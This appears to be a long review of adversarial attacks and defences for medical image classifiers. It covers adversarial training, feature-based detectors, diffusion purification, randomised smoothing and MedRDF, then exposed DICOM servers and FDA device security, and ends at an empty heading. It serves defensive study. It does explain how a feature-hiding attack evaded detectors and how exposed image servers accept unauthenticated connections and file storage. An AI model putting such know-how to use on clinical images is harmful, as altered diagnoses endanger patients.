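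The resistance gained from adversarial training did not carry over to AdvDrop, which removes fine detail instead of adding a perturbation. At the strongest setting, AdvDrop changed 56% of the ordinary ResNet's answers and 76% of the adversarially trained ResNet's. The transformer also did worse after adversarial training, though the larger ResNet did better. Training a network to resist small pixel changes therefore may not protect it against other alterations, and can make it more vulnerable to them.

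*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarially trained X-ray and ultrasound classifiers remained sensitive to ordinary changes in contrast. The paper's method, RTDA, trains the network on attacked images and penalises differences between its outputs for the clean, attacked and contrast-altered versions of the same image. On X-rays, RTDA kept its accuracy on clean images and handled high contrast much better than plain adversarial training, but it was 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate under stronger attacks. On ultrasound, both methods lost accuracy on clean images, though RTDA still scored above 70% under the strongest attack.

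On mammograms, RTDA was the most robust method up to ε = 8, and even the undefended network stayed above 50% accuracy until about ε = 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that the high resolution, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, makes attacks harder. But their ε probably limits the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes) rather than the change in each pixel. An overall size of 5, spread evenly over a million pixels, changes each pixel by only about 1.2 grey levels. Random guessing would also score 50% on a two-class task, so the undefended network may have been about as fragile as other medical classifiers.

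### Rare diseases and scarce data

The effects of adversarial training also vary by disease. Han and colleagues obtained good results on X-rays except for pneumonia, where performance was less accurate and less stable after adversarial training. They suggest the cause was too few examples. At a prevalence of 2.4%, a random batch of 64 X-rays contains one or two cases of pneumonia on average, and about a fifth of batches contain none. A network can therefore reduce its average loss under attack while learning little about the rare disease. On X-rays from another institution, the robust network was also slightly worse than the ordinary one at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lung tissue.

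Developers can partly address this by balancing the classes. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues discarded image pieces from the larger classes, but that wastes data, and robust training generally needs more data than ordinary training. When Han and colleagues trained on 1%, 10% and all of their X-rays, the network with dual statistics kept improving on most diseases. The network with shared statistics performed about as well on three of the diseases with 19,103 X-rays as with 191,027. More data may therefore help only if the training method can make use of it.

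Few hospitals have 191,027 labelled images of any one kind, but many have large archives of unlabelled ones. TRADES can use these because its second term compares the network's predictions before and after an attack, without needing the correct diagnosis. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary network to label the extra images, then trains a robust network on them. The robust network would also learn the first network's mistakes, so a hospital would still need expert labels for diseases the first network tends to miss.

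## Experiments in detecting, cleaning and averaging images

A hospital that buys a sealed classifier can't retrain it but can add software around it. The software can check for signs of an attack and reject the image, clean the image before classification, or classify many noisy copies and take a vote. These defences add computation to every diagnosis, whereas adversarial training adds it only during development. Cleaning and voting need only the classifier's outputs, but most detectors also need values from inside the network, which a manufacturer may not expose.

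### How detectors use internal features

ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers and uses them to classify it. These numbers, and similar ones from earlier layers, are the network's internal features. Images with the same diagnosis tend to have similar features, so a detector can flag an image whose features are unlike those of any real patient's image.

Yao, He and colleagues tested several such detectors in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and defined them in an extended paper, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023). Kernel density adds up how similar the new image's features are to those of each training image with the same label. A typical pneumonia X-ray scores high because it is close to many of these training images, while an image far from all of them scores close to zero. The Mahalanobis distance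 measures how far the features lie from the training average, relative to how much they normally vary in that direction.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances r₁ to r_N from the new image to its N nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / [ (1/N) Σ ln(rₙ / r_N) ]

Suppose an ordinary X-ray has four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7. An attacked X-ray that lies far from other images might have neighbours at 9, 9.5, 9.8 and 10. These distances are nearly equal, so the logarithms of their ratios are close to zero and the LID rises to about 23. Other detectors are small classifiers that learn to tell attacked images from unaltered ones by their features.

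Detectors of this kind produced the near-perfect results that Ma and colleagues reported in 2019. Yao and colleagues explain why ordinary attacks are so conspicuous. In a two-class network, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to feature i is

(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

Here p₁ is the probability of the label the attacker wants, and the two w's are the weights connecting the feature to the two outputs. The first factor is always positive and the weights do not change during the attack, so the gradient pushes each feature in the same direction at every step. The attacker can change features only by changing pixels, so the features may not follow the gradient exactly. In practice, they moved in similar directions from step to step and under different attacks.

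Features of medical images also moved further than those of ordinary photographs. When the team tried to raise the features as much as possible by changing each pixel by at most 1/256, or one grey level, the average value in one late layer rose from 0.375 to 2.048 for retinal photographs, but only from 0.190 to 0.264 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The extended paper reports the same contrast with the larger ImageNet photographs. But if features are this easy to move, it may also be easy to return them to their normal range.

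### Hiding from the detectors

Yao and colleagues tested this with an attack that had to produce the wrong label while keeping the altered image's features, at every layer, close to those of real images with that label. The table shows the share of attacked images that each detector caught when its threshold also rejected 10% of unaltered images. Every attack used PGD with a budget of 1/256 against ResNet-50.

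| Detector | Retina, ordinary attack | Retina, hidden attack | Chest X-ray, ordinary attack | Chest X-ray, hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.6% | 13.2% | 100% | 50.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LID | 98.6% | 35.5% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Learned detector (support vector machine) | 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Learned detector (neural network) | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 0% |

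A detector that picked images at random would have caught 10%, so most of these did no better than chance. The hidden attack still produced the wrong diagnosis on 99.5% of the retinal photographs and 90.9% of the X-rays.

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0% on the X-rays, so it scored every attacked image as more typical than every real one. A detector that also rejected unusually typical images would have caught them. The attacker could then aim for an average Mahalanobis distance instead of the smallest possible one.

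Keeping the detector secret would not have helped much. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not which detector was in use, and the same altered images evaded several detectors. In a second test, which was harder for the attacker, the attacker knew only the classifier's design. The images were created on a substitute network, with each pixel changed by at most four grey levels. They fooled the retinal classifier 68.2% of the time. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC was 9.1%, and LID's was 68.0%.

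The extended paper adds 1,486 CT scans of patients with bleeding in the brain. Kernel density caught only 23.1% of the images altered by the hidden PGD attack, down from 100%, but the support vector machine still caught 51.5%. Some detectors may therefore force an attacker to make several attempts.

Attacks that target one detector are less effective against the others. An attack aimed only at kernel density lowered that detector's AUC on retinal photographs to 51.6%, but the neural-network detector still scored 95.0%. The new attack's advantage is that it weakened all the detectors together. One row of the comparison with older attacks looks like a copying error, because the retinal results for one attack are identical to the X-ray results for another in all five columns.

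### False alarms and weaker signals

If someone altered one image in 1,000, a detector that rejects 10% of unaltered images would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack, even if it caught every attack. Staff would probably stop investigating the alarms.

Detection is also harder when the perturbation is small. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer images, reports high detection accuracy only above a certain perturbation size. Missing smaller perturbations is less of a problem because they fooled the classifiers less often.

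Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, built a detector that does not need the diagnostic network's features. It combines a small convolutional network with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that uses simple statistics, such as the distribution of brightness and the amount of fine-grained variation. Against 40-step PGD, the detector had an AUC of 0.863 at ε = 0.003 and 0.919 at ε = 0.006 (about 1.5 grey levels). It produced 108 false alarms, compared with 138 for the convolutional network alone, and took 2.74 milliseconds per image.

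That is fast enough for almost any device, but the attacker in this test knew nothing about the random forest. Chahid and colleagues acknowledge that someone could attack the whole system, and argue that decision trees inherently resist gradient attacks because they have no gradients. An attacker can get around this by querying the detector or by training a substitute model that has gradients. An attacker who knew which statistics the forest used could also look for a smoother perturbation that changed them less.

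### Cleaning with an autoencoder

Cleaning, or purification, is meant to recover a usable image from an attacked one instead of rejecting it. In a denoising autoencoder, an encoder compresses the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The developer trains both parts on pairs of attacked and original images to reduce the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. The short list has little room for a faint pattern that varies from pixel to pixel, so the decoder tends to leave the pattern out.

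Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, put an autoencoder in front of classifiers that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. PGD attacks lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it again by at most 16%, though these maximums may come from different settings.

MagNet, an older system, combines an autoencoder that cleans images with a detector that rejects the worst ones. *HQMSGAN* reports that MagNet's accuracy fell to 0% under some C&W attacks.

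### Cleaning with a diffusion model

Most recent purification methods use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise. During training, the developer adds a random amount of noise to a real image and teaches the network to predict what was added. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model as a defence. It first adds noise to the incoming image x:

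xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · noise

The number aₜ starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as the step count t rises. The model then removes the noise gradually, from step t back to step 0, and the classifier receives the result.

In a typical model with 1,000 steps, √a₁₀₀ is about 0.95 and the noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.015 at each pixel is less than a twentieth of that standard deviation. According to *LightPure* (2024), purification needs only 7.5% to 15% of the full number of steps.

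Noise alone would not defeat the attack, because the perturbation changes all the pixels in a coordinated way. In the earlier linear example, noise of this strength would typically shift the classifier's score by about 0.7, compared with about 7 for the perturbation. Purification works only if the model that rebuilds the image removes the perturbation along with the noise.

The same process can erase signs of disease. A faint spot ten grey levels brighter than its surroundings is also far weaker than the noise at each pixel. If the spot covers 30 by 30 pixels, averaging over it reduces the noise to about 0.01, and the spot's brightness of 0.037 still stands out. If it covers only 5 by 5 pixels, the averaged noise is 0.064, which hides the spot. The model must then estimate what was there from its training data, in which most tissue has no spot.

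Choosing the amount of noise is therefore a compromise. *TARO* (2026) describes how, in everyday images, too little noise can leave traces of the attack and too much can remove the details that determine the label. *Adversarial Purification via Super Resolution and Diffusion* (2025) points out that purification can change an image more than the attack did. Its examples include unaltered photographs in which purification removed the main object or distorted its texture.

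Chahid and colleagues say that denoising could remove tiny calcium deposits from mammograms and small fractures from X-rays, but they do not measure the loss. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, report results for two simpler cleaning methods on chest X-rays of healthy people and of patients with COVID-19 or other viral pneumonia. Even without an attack, randomly resizing and padding the X-rays cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.6% to 53.0%. ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds the image, cut it to 82.3%.

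### Purification of brain scans and tissue slides

*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage by purifying only suspicious images. The system is for federated learning, and each hospital runs the defence on its own computers. A masked autoencoder, trained to rebuild images with 75% of their patches missing, first reconstructs each scan. The system sends the scans with the largest reconstruction errors to a diffusion model and applies more denoising steps to the most suspicious ones. Scans with smaller errors go straight to the classifier.

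The team tested this on Br35H, a set of 3,000 brain MRI scans with and without tumours. The comparison was pFedDef, a federated form of adversarial training:

| System | Accuracy on unaltered scans | Accuracy under 7-step PGD, ε = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| pFedDef | 98.33% | 49.50% |
| MedFedPure | 97.67% | 87.33% |

The gain is hard to explain from the method described. The system purifies the 18% of scans with the largest errors. If it applied that rule to a test set in which every scan was attacked, purification could raise accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, but the table shows a difference of 38. The team may have set the threshold on unaltered scans, so that far more than 18% of the attacked ones exceeded it. Otherwise, much of the gain must come from differences between the classifiers. Either way, the system would purify about 18% of scans even when none were attacked.

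The paper also reports one of its CIFAR-10 results as 69.13% in the text but 51.43% in the table. Karami and colleagues leave faster purification and attacks that adapt to the defence for future work.

Al-kharsan and Rajkó (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Feature Denoising and Using NNMF for Robust Brain Tumor Classification*, extract a short list of features from each MRI scan and clean those instead of the pixels. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.10, the defence raised accuracy from 0.47% to 59.5%. If ε limited changes to the extracted features, it can't be compared with an ε for pixels. Accuracy on unaltered scans was 85.1%, whereas convolutional networks can exceed 97% on brain tumour scans. For most hospitals, that lower accuracy would outweigh protection against a rare attack.

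Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, use a different kind of image generator, trained in competition with a second network that classifies images as real or generated. They report favourable results compared with adversarial training and other purifiers. They describe their work as the first use of purification in medical image analysis, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) had already applied a DiffPure-style method to tissue slides showing the spread of cancer.

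### How long purification takes

DiffPure's running time is proportional to its number of denoising steps, because each step is a pass through a large network and all of them must finish before the classifier can start. Newer methods use fewer steps. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per image, and RISE's *We are making large AI models you can trust* gives about one second for DiffCAP, which stops as soon as an image meets its criterion for being clean enough.

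One second per image would hardly matter for a single retinal photograph, but a CT scan with 300 slices would take five minutes, longer than the entire 2.8-minute round trip of the hospital service described earlier. Researchers measured these speeds on everyday images, and a phone or microscope computer would be slower than their hardware.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing replaces one diagnosis with a vote. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Unlike the other defences, it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) sets out, that no change within a certain distance of the image can alter the winning label. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models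 via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) gives that distance as

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to attack among all those that give the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies. This classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, and the image lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from that boundary. If the attacker moves the image by less than this distance, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the original side, so the vote does not change.

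Suppose σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, and 99% of noisy copies get the same label. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 0.58. This is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing each by 4/255 gives a length of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

which is more than ten times the guaranteed radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers only about 0.4 grey levels per value. To cover a length of 6.1 with the same 99% agreement, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the full range from black to white. No diagnosis would survive that.

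The guarantee is stronger against concentrated changes, since a radius of 0.58 allows a single value to change by as much as 148 grey levels. It also looks better on small images, because a 4/255 change to every value in a 28 by 28 pixel colour image has a length of only 0.76. Certificates from MedMNIST-sized images could therefore overstate the protection at clinical resolution. A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, so a classifier that confidently calls a melanoma benign can receive a certificate for the wrong diagnosis.

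The software can only estimate p from the votes. If 100 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius to about 0.38. Establishing with the same confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 unanimous votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 votes per image.

At the speeds measured in the malaria study, 100 votes would take 1.1 seconds with MobileNetV3 and 10.3 seconds with the quantised Swin-Tiny. 10,000 votes would take nearly two minutes and about 17 minutes, respectively. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed as the method's main weakness.

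Randomised smoothing can in principle work with any classifier, but the classifier has to recognise noisy images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that ordinary classifiers tend to recognise them poorly. Developers usually either train the classifier on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. A hospital that cannot retrain its classifier can only add the denoiser. Medical research on the guarantees that smoothing provides is recent. *CalCErt* (2026) extends them from the predicted label to the classifier's stated confidence, so that an attacker cannot make a doubtful diagnosis look certain.

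### MedRDF

Xu and colleagues designed MedRDF as a voting system for medical classifiers already in use. It makes 10,000 copies of each image and adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. It then applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and classifies the results. If the two leading labels are too close in votes, the system gives no answer.

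The results for ResNet-50 were strong. The attacks allowed changes of up to eight grey levels:

| Images and system | Unaltered | 7-step PGD | 100-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays, no defence | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, MedRDF | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Skin lesions, no defence | 73.0% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Skin lesions, MedRDF | 68.7% | 78.5% | 66.4% | 69.1% |

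The filter was essential for some classifiers. AG-Sononet-16, a network designed for ultrasound, scored 93.4% on unaltered X-rays but only 28.2% on X-rays with added noise and no filtering, which is no better than guessing among three labels. With the filter, MedRDF raised the score to 87.0%.

Reducing the number of copies of each X-ray from 10,000 to 100 cut the voting time from 3.8 seconds to 0.1 seconds and lowered accuracy under attack by about one percentage point. A hospital that wants the vote without a formal certificate could therefore use far fewer copies than Xu and colleagues chose.

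MedRDF also outputs a measure of how decisive the vote was. With three labels, the team considered a result reliable if the leading label beat the second by at least a third of all votes. On unaltered X-rays, ResNet-50 with MedRDF was wrong in 8.6% of cases. The rule flagged most of these errors (7.2% of all cases), along with correct answers in another 0.6% of cases. Sending the flagged cases to a doctor would be worthwhile even without attacks.

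The system's formal guarantee is narrower than that of randomised smoothing. It limits to 0.1% the chance that the winner in a random sample of votes differs from the winner in an unlimited number of votes. It does not limit what an attacker can do, and the usual certificate for randomised smoothing does not apply because it assumes Gaussian noise.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

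An adaptive attack targets the whole system, including the defence. For a purifier, the attacker computes the gradient through both the cleaning step and the classifier. If a defence uses random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many samples. A test without such an attack measures only whether the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

That can still be useful, because a hospital might face malicious software written before it installed its defence. But the result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a determined attacker. The detectors caught nearly 100% of attacked images until Yao and colleagues changed the attacker's goal, keeping the same classifier and perturbation budget. Near-perfect detection rates therefore mostly measure how conspicuous an attack is when it isn't designed to avoid detection.

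MedRDF's results suggest that the attacks used to test it also did not account for the defence. On skin lesions, its accuracy was 68.7% on unaltered images and 78.5% after 7-step PGD, so an attacker who knew about the vote could have done more harm by leaving the images unaltered. The team appears to have computed the perturbations on the undefended classifier and then passed the altered images to MedRDF. This also makes the comparison with adversarial training unfair, because an adversarially trained network has no separate defence that an attack could leave out. On the X-rays, under 100-step PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 61.4% accuracy and MedRDF had 91.2%.

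The other medical papers have a similar gap, and Fime and colleagues' tests of TTC and CLIPure appear to have it too. Chahid and colleagues describe their attacks as non-adaptive, and Karami and colleagues leave adaptive attacks for future work. Ashraf and colleagues cleaned images that FGSM and PGD had already altered, and Zhang and colleagues report performance under "standard attacks". Al-kharsan and Rajkó used AutoAttack, a strong attack that is adaptive only if it runs through the denoiser as well as the classifier.

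Research on everyday images suggests that adaptive tests would give lower figures. DiffPure's original evaluation used an approximate gradient because the full one needed too much memory. *ADBM* (2024) explains that later researchers found this approximation flawed, but that their replacements either missed part of the gradient or used too few steps or noise samples. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purifiers as particularly susceptible when the attacker computes gradients accurately. According to *LightPure*, purifiers usually do worse than adversarial training against adaptive attacks.

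The table includes adversarial training for comparison:

| Defence | Retraining needed | Delay per image | Effect on unaltered images | Strongest attack faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors based on internal features | Classifier unchanged, but the detector needs example images | One pass and a comparison with stored features | 10% rejected at the threshold tested | Attack that hides its features; detectors caught 0% to 51% under PGD on retinal photographs and X-rays |
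| Statistical detector (Chahid and colleagues) | Separate detector only | 2.74 ms | 108 false alarms in the test | 40-step PGD, unaware of the defence |
| Autoencoder (Ashraf and colleagues) | Autoencoder only | One extra network pass | May lose fine detail | PGD, unaware of the defence |
| MedFedPure (Karami and colleagues) | Detector, purifier and federated classifier | Many network passes for flagged scans | 97.67% accuracy, against 98.33% for pFedDef | 7-step PGD, not adaptive |
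| MedRDF (Xu and colleagues) | None | 3.8 s for 10,000 copies of an X-ray | Accuracy 1 point lower on X-rays, 4 points lower on skin lesions | 100-step PGD and C&W, apparently computed on the undefended classifier |
| Randomised smoothing | Usually training on noisy images, or an added denoiser | 1.1 to 10.3 s for 100 votes on the malaria study's processor | Worse as noise increases | Any change within the guaranteed radius, by proof |
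| Adversarial training | Full retraining | None | Accuracy 2 to 12 points lower on MedMNIST | AutoAttack, run directly on the trained network |

MedRDF is the easiest of these to add to a sealed classifier, and its missing test would be fairly quick to run, because noise and a median filter take little computation. Diffusion purifiers are much harder to test. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a first attack that failed because its gradients carried no usable signal, which made the defence look robust. A second attack succeeded, but each A100, a powerful data-centre processor, could handle only 16 images a day. At that rate, one processor would need more than five weeks to test 600 brain scans.

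## Observations of deployed systems

In the experiments on attacks and defences, researchers altered images and passed them directly to a classifier. Outside the laboratory, an attacker first has to reach the image. Internet scans show which image servers a stranger could contact, reviews of authorised devices point to weaknesses in the equipment around them, and incident reports describe what has gone wrong in use. None of this evidence gives a success rate for attacks, because nobody who gathered it attacked a deployed classifier.

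### Image servers on the open internet

Hospitals should keep DICOM servers on internal networks, because the standard makes passwords and encryption optional. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (July 2026) describes a January 2026 search by a team at the Technical University of Denmark for DICOM servers that anyone on the internet could contact. The team scanned the IPv4 address space, trying five ports that DICOM programs commonly use at each address. They ran the scan three times because many DICOM programs run on ordinary office computers that are not always on.

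About 3.1 million addresses responded in some way. The software tried to open a DICOM connection to each one without a username or password, then sent an echo request, which only checks that a server is working. It never searched for patients or opened an image. The software found 6,646 apparent DICOM servers.

Many of the exposed addresses were probably not real hospital systems. Security researchers run honeypots (decoy servers that record what intruders do) and network telescopes (ranges of unused addresses that record stray traffic). The Danish team discarded 1,419 addresses that responded on more than three of the five ports, which real hospital systems rarely do, and another 1,194 that left out the software identifier required by the DICOM standard. These checks, and others for a few rarer signs, removed 2,625 addresses in total and cut the apparent exposure by 39%.

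Of the 4,021 servers left, 42 refused the connection. The other 3,979 accepted it without credentials and answered the echo request, so the team classed them as vulnerable. Of these, 1,551 ran software versions with known flaws that an intruder could exploit remotely. The team identified the flaws by comparing version numbers with public lists and did not try to exploit any.

The filter relies on plausible signs but could be wrong in either direction. The team acknowledges that real servers might also omit the identifier. If all 1,194 servers without one were real and open, the vulnerable total would rise to about 5,170. The team also learned, while notifying vendors, of 147 decoys that imitate the OsiriX viewer program, and it is unclear whether the filter had caught them.

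It is also hard to tell who runs these servers. The team could link only five addresses to hospitals and a few more to clinics. By April, about half of the services the team had reached in January no longer responded, and fewer than 5% of those came back online.

### Why the counts differ

Other teams counted exposed servers at about the same time. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, ran their own scan in October 2025. Huq and Alves, in *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, used records from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and contacted no servers. Yazdanmehr (2023) reported an earlier count in *Millions of Patient Records at Risk*.

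| Source | Date of data | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is That Really My X-Ray?* | January 2026 | Servers that accept a stranger's connection, without suspected decoys | 3,979 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | Endpoints that respond as DICOM, even to refuse | 9,141 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | Endpoints that accept a connection | 4,562 |
| Brüggemann and colleagues | October 2025 | Endpoints that give patient data to anyone | 1,780 |
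| Huq and Alves | November–December 2025 | Servers listed by Shodan | 3,627 |
| Yazdanmehr | 2023 | Servers, without decoys and veterinary systems | 3,806 |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. An endpoint is one port at one address, so a single computer can have several. The 9,141 endpoints belonged to 8,169 computers, and about half of the endpoints did not allow a working connection. Brüggemann and colleagues also scanned part of the IPv6 address space, which added only 20 computers.

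For ethical reasons, they did not look at the data on the servers, so they could not separate decoys from real systems. When they wrote to the operators, 26 people answered their questionnaire, and 13 of them volunteered that the system was a decoy. Decoy operators may have been more willing than hospitals to reply, but the answers support the Danish team's decision to filter out decoys.

The similarity between Huq and Alves's total of 3,627 and the Danish total of 3,979 is misleading, because Huq and Alves included 1,175 servers that gave no software identifier, which the Danish team treated as the mark of a decoy. Without them, Huq and Alves's total would be 2,452. Huq and Alves also say they checked each server's identifier against known DICOM software, which is hard to reconcile with 1,175 servers that did not give one.

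The Danish team's server total matches Yazdanmehr's, and Yazdanmehr found personal details of about 16 million people on the exposed servers. The team takes this as a sign that its own servers hold real records too. They may, but the match is weak evidence because the set of exposed servers changes quickly. When Brüggemann and colleagues repeated their scan after four weeks, 3,004 DICOM systems had disappeared and 2,854 new ones had appeared. Many had probably just changed address.

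National figures vary even more. For the United Kingdom, Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 systems, Huq and Alves list 75, and Brüggemann and colleagues found 133. Rapid7, a security company, focused on healthcare systems that responded on one port. These counts all omit phone apps and portable devices that send images through ordinary web services, although such devices make up much of the Internet of Medical Things.

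### Reading an image and altering one

A server that accepts a connection may still refuse to release images, or may release them without letting a stranger change them. Brüggemann and colleagues connected to 4,562 endpoints, of which 1,903 supported searches and 1,780 returned a patient record. The team requested only the first record and checked only the status code, so it does not know how many of the records were real.

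Many of the servers may have returned no data because they could receive files but not send them. Of the 3,806 servers in Yazdanmehr's figures, 1,159 offered search and retrieval, and the other 2,647 offered only storage. An attacker who wants to perturb a particular patient's X-ray needs the original, which a storage-only server would not supply. Such a server might still accept a forged image if it did not check who sent it.

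None of the teams reports changing an image on someone else's server, which could have harmed a patient, so the evidence that outsiders could change images is indirect. The Danish team installed four archive servers and two viewer programs on its own computers, with the firewall turned off. In every basic installation, a client that completed the opening handshake could use the full set of DICOM commands, including the one that stores files. Brüggemann and colleagues identified 397 exposed systems running versions of a common DICOM toolkit with two severe flaws, which could let an intruder write files and run programs. An intruder with that access can usually change anything on the server.

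The timing of an attack on a classifier also matters. In the hospital service that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, the classifier returns its result within minutes of the scan. An intruder who alters the archived copy the next day may mislead a doctor who opens it, but cannot change that earlier result. To do so, the intruder would need to be in place on the scanner, the gateway or the archive before the scan arrived. Yazdanmehr advises vendors to refuse new images for an existing series after a set time, such as an hour. This would protect older records, but not a new scan during the few minutes in which the classifier reads it.

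None of the counts shows how many exposed servers send images to a classifier. The figure of 3,979 servers therefore measures poor security in medical imaging, and only an unknown fraction of those servers would be useful for an adversarial attack.

### Weak points around authorised devices

An attacker can reach a classifier through the equipment that feeds it data, even when the archive is secure. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues examined 15 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They focused on false data injection, in which an attacker feeds altered data to a device while it is in use, for example by adding an adversarial perturbation at the camera or on the network.

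For each device, the team used public information to find out what kind of model it contained, whether anyone had published an attack on a similar model, and which equipment supplied its data. The team then looked for known security flaws in that equipment. On this basis, it judged 11 of the 15 devices vulnerable to false data injection, which could have consequences ranging from loss of vision to death.

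Five of the 15 products handle diagnostic images: one reads mammograms, one looks for lesions during endoscopy, two analyse retinal photographs, and one examines prostate tissue. The rest include several that manage diabetes and others that analyse heart rhythms, breathing or brain activity. The team lists a known flaw in connected equipment for all five imaging products. Both retinal products use a camera that comes with a Windows 7 computer, an operating system Microsoft stopped supporting years ago. The tissue product's flaw is in the scanner, and exploiting it requires local access.

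The 11 devices are theoretically open to attack, but the team did not attack any of them, and it had to guess the manufacturer's algorithm for seven of the 15. The published attacks were on models of a similar type, sometimes from another field of medicine. Nobody has shown that an intruder could get into one of these cameras and then deliver a perturbation that fools the product attached to it. A sample of 15 is also too small to estimate what percentage of the more than 1,000 devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 are open to attack.

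Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA before a product goes on sale. For over 65% of AI devices, the summary either did not mention how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the team considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, and mentions have become more common since.

This finding has two limitations. A summary contains only what the FDA can release, so a manufacturer may have done a thorough assessment that the public cannot see. The team also set its own standard of adequacy, arguing that the usual methods examine a device's own hardware and software but neglect how a flaw in a third-party camera could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Still, a hospital usually cannot tell from the public record whether the manufacturer considered this problem.

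### Adverse event reports and recalls

Manufacturers, hospitals and volunteers report malfunctions, injuries and deaths to the FDA's database of adverse events. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 reports about AI devices in the database from 2015 to 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. The most common problem was "Poor Quality Image", with 421 reports. Another 103 reports concerned false negative results, in which the device missed a condition, and 295 had no problem category.

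The experiments with blur and compression showed that poor image quality is a hazard for classifiers, but a successful adversarial perturbation leaves an image that looks normal. An attack that hid a tumour would more likely appear among the 103 false negatives, if anyone reported it.

A wrong result would be reported only if somebody discovered the error, which may take months or years for a missed cancer, and then blamed the device and wrote a report. The reports contain names, dates, event types and short written accounts. One from 2024 records that an AI program had labeled an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as false. The account would read the same whether the program had made an ordinary mistake or someone had tampered with its input.

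To determine whether an altered image caused an error, an investigator would need the exact file that the classifier received, an untouched copy from the scanner, and the version of the classifier in use that day. Comparing the files would show whether any pixels had changed, and running the classifier on both would show whether the change caused the error. The written reports in the database cannot replace this test. They also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because many faults go unreported and nobody records how often each device is used.

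Recalls reveal security weaknesses more often, because they concern faults that a manufacturer can name and correct. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall of insulin pump remote controllers over a potential security flaw, which the FDA placed in its most serious class and which affected more than 90,000 users. They also list a recall of 828 CT scanners because software faults could produce false marks in images or mislabel their orientation. Either fault could mislead a classifier without any attacker. A recall for an adversarial weakness would be harder to justify on the same grounds, since almost every ordinary classifier has such a weakness.

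### The record of real attacks

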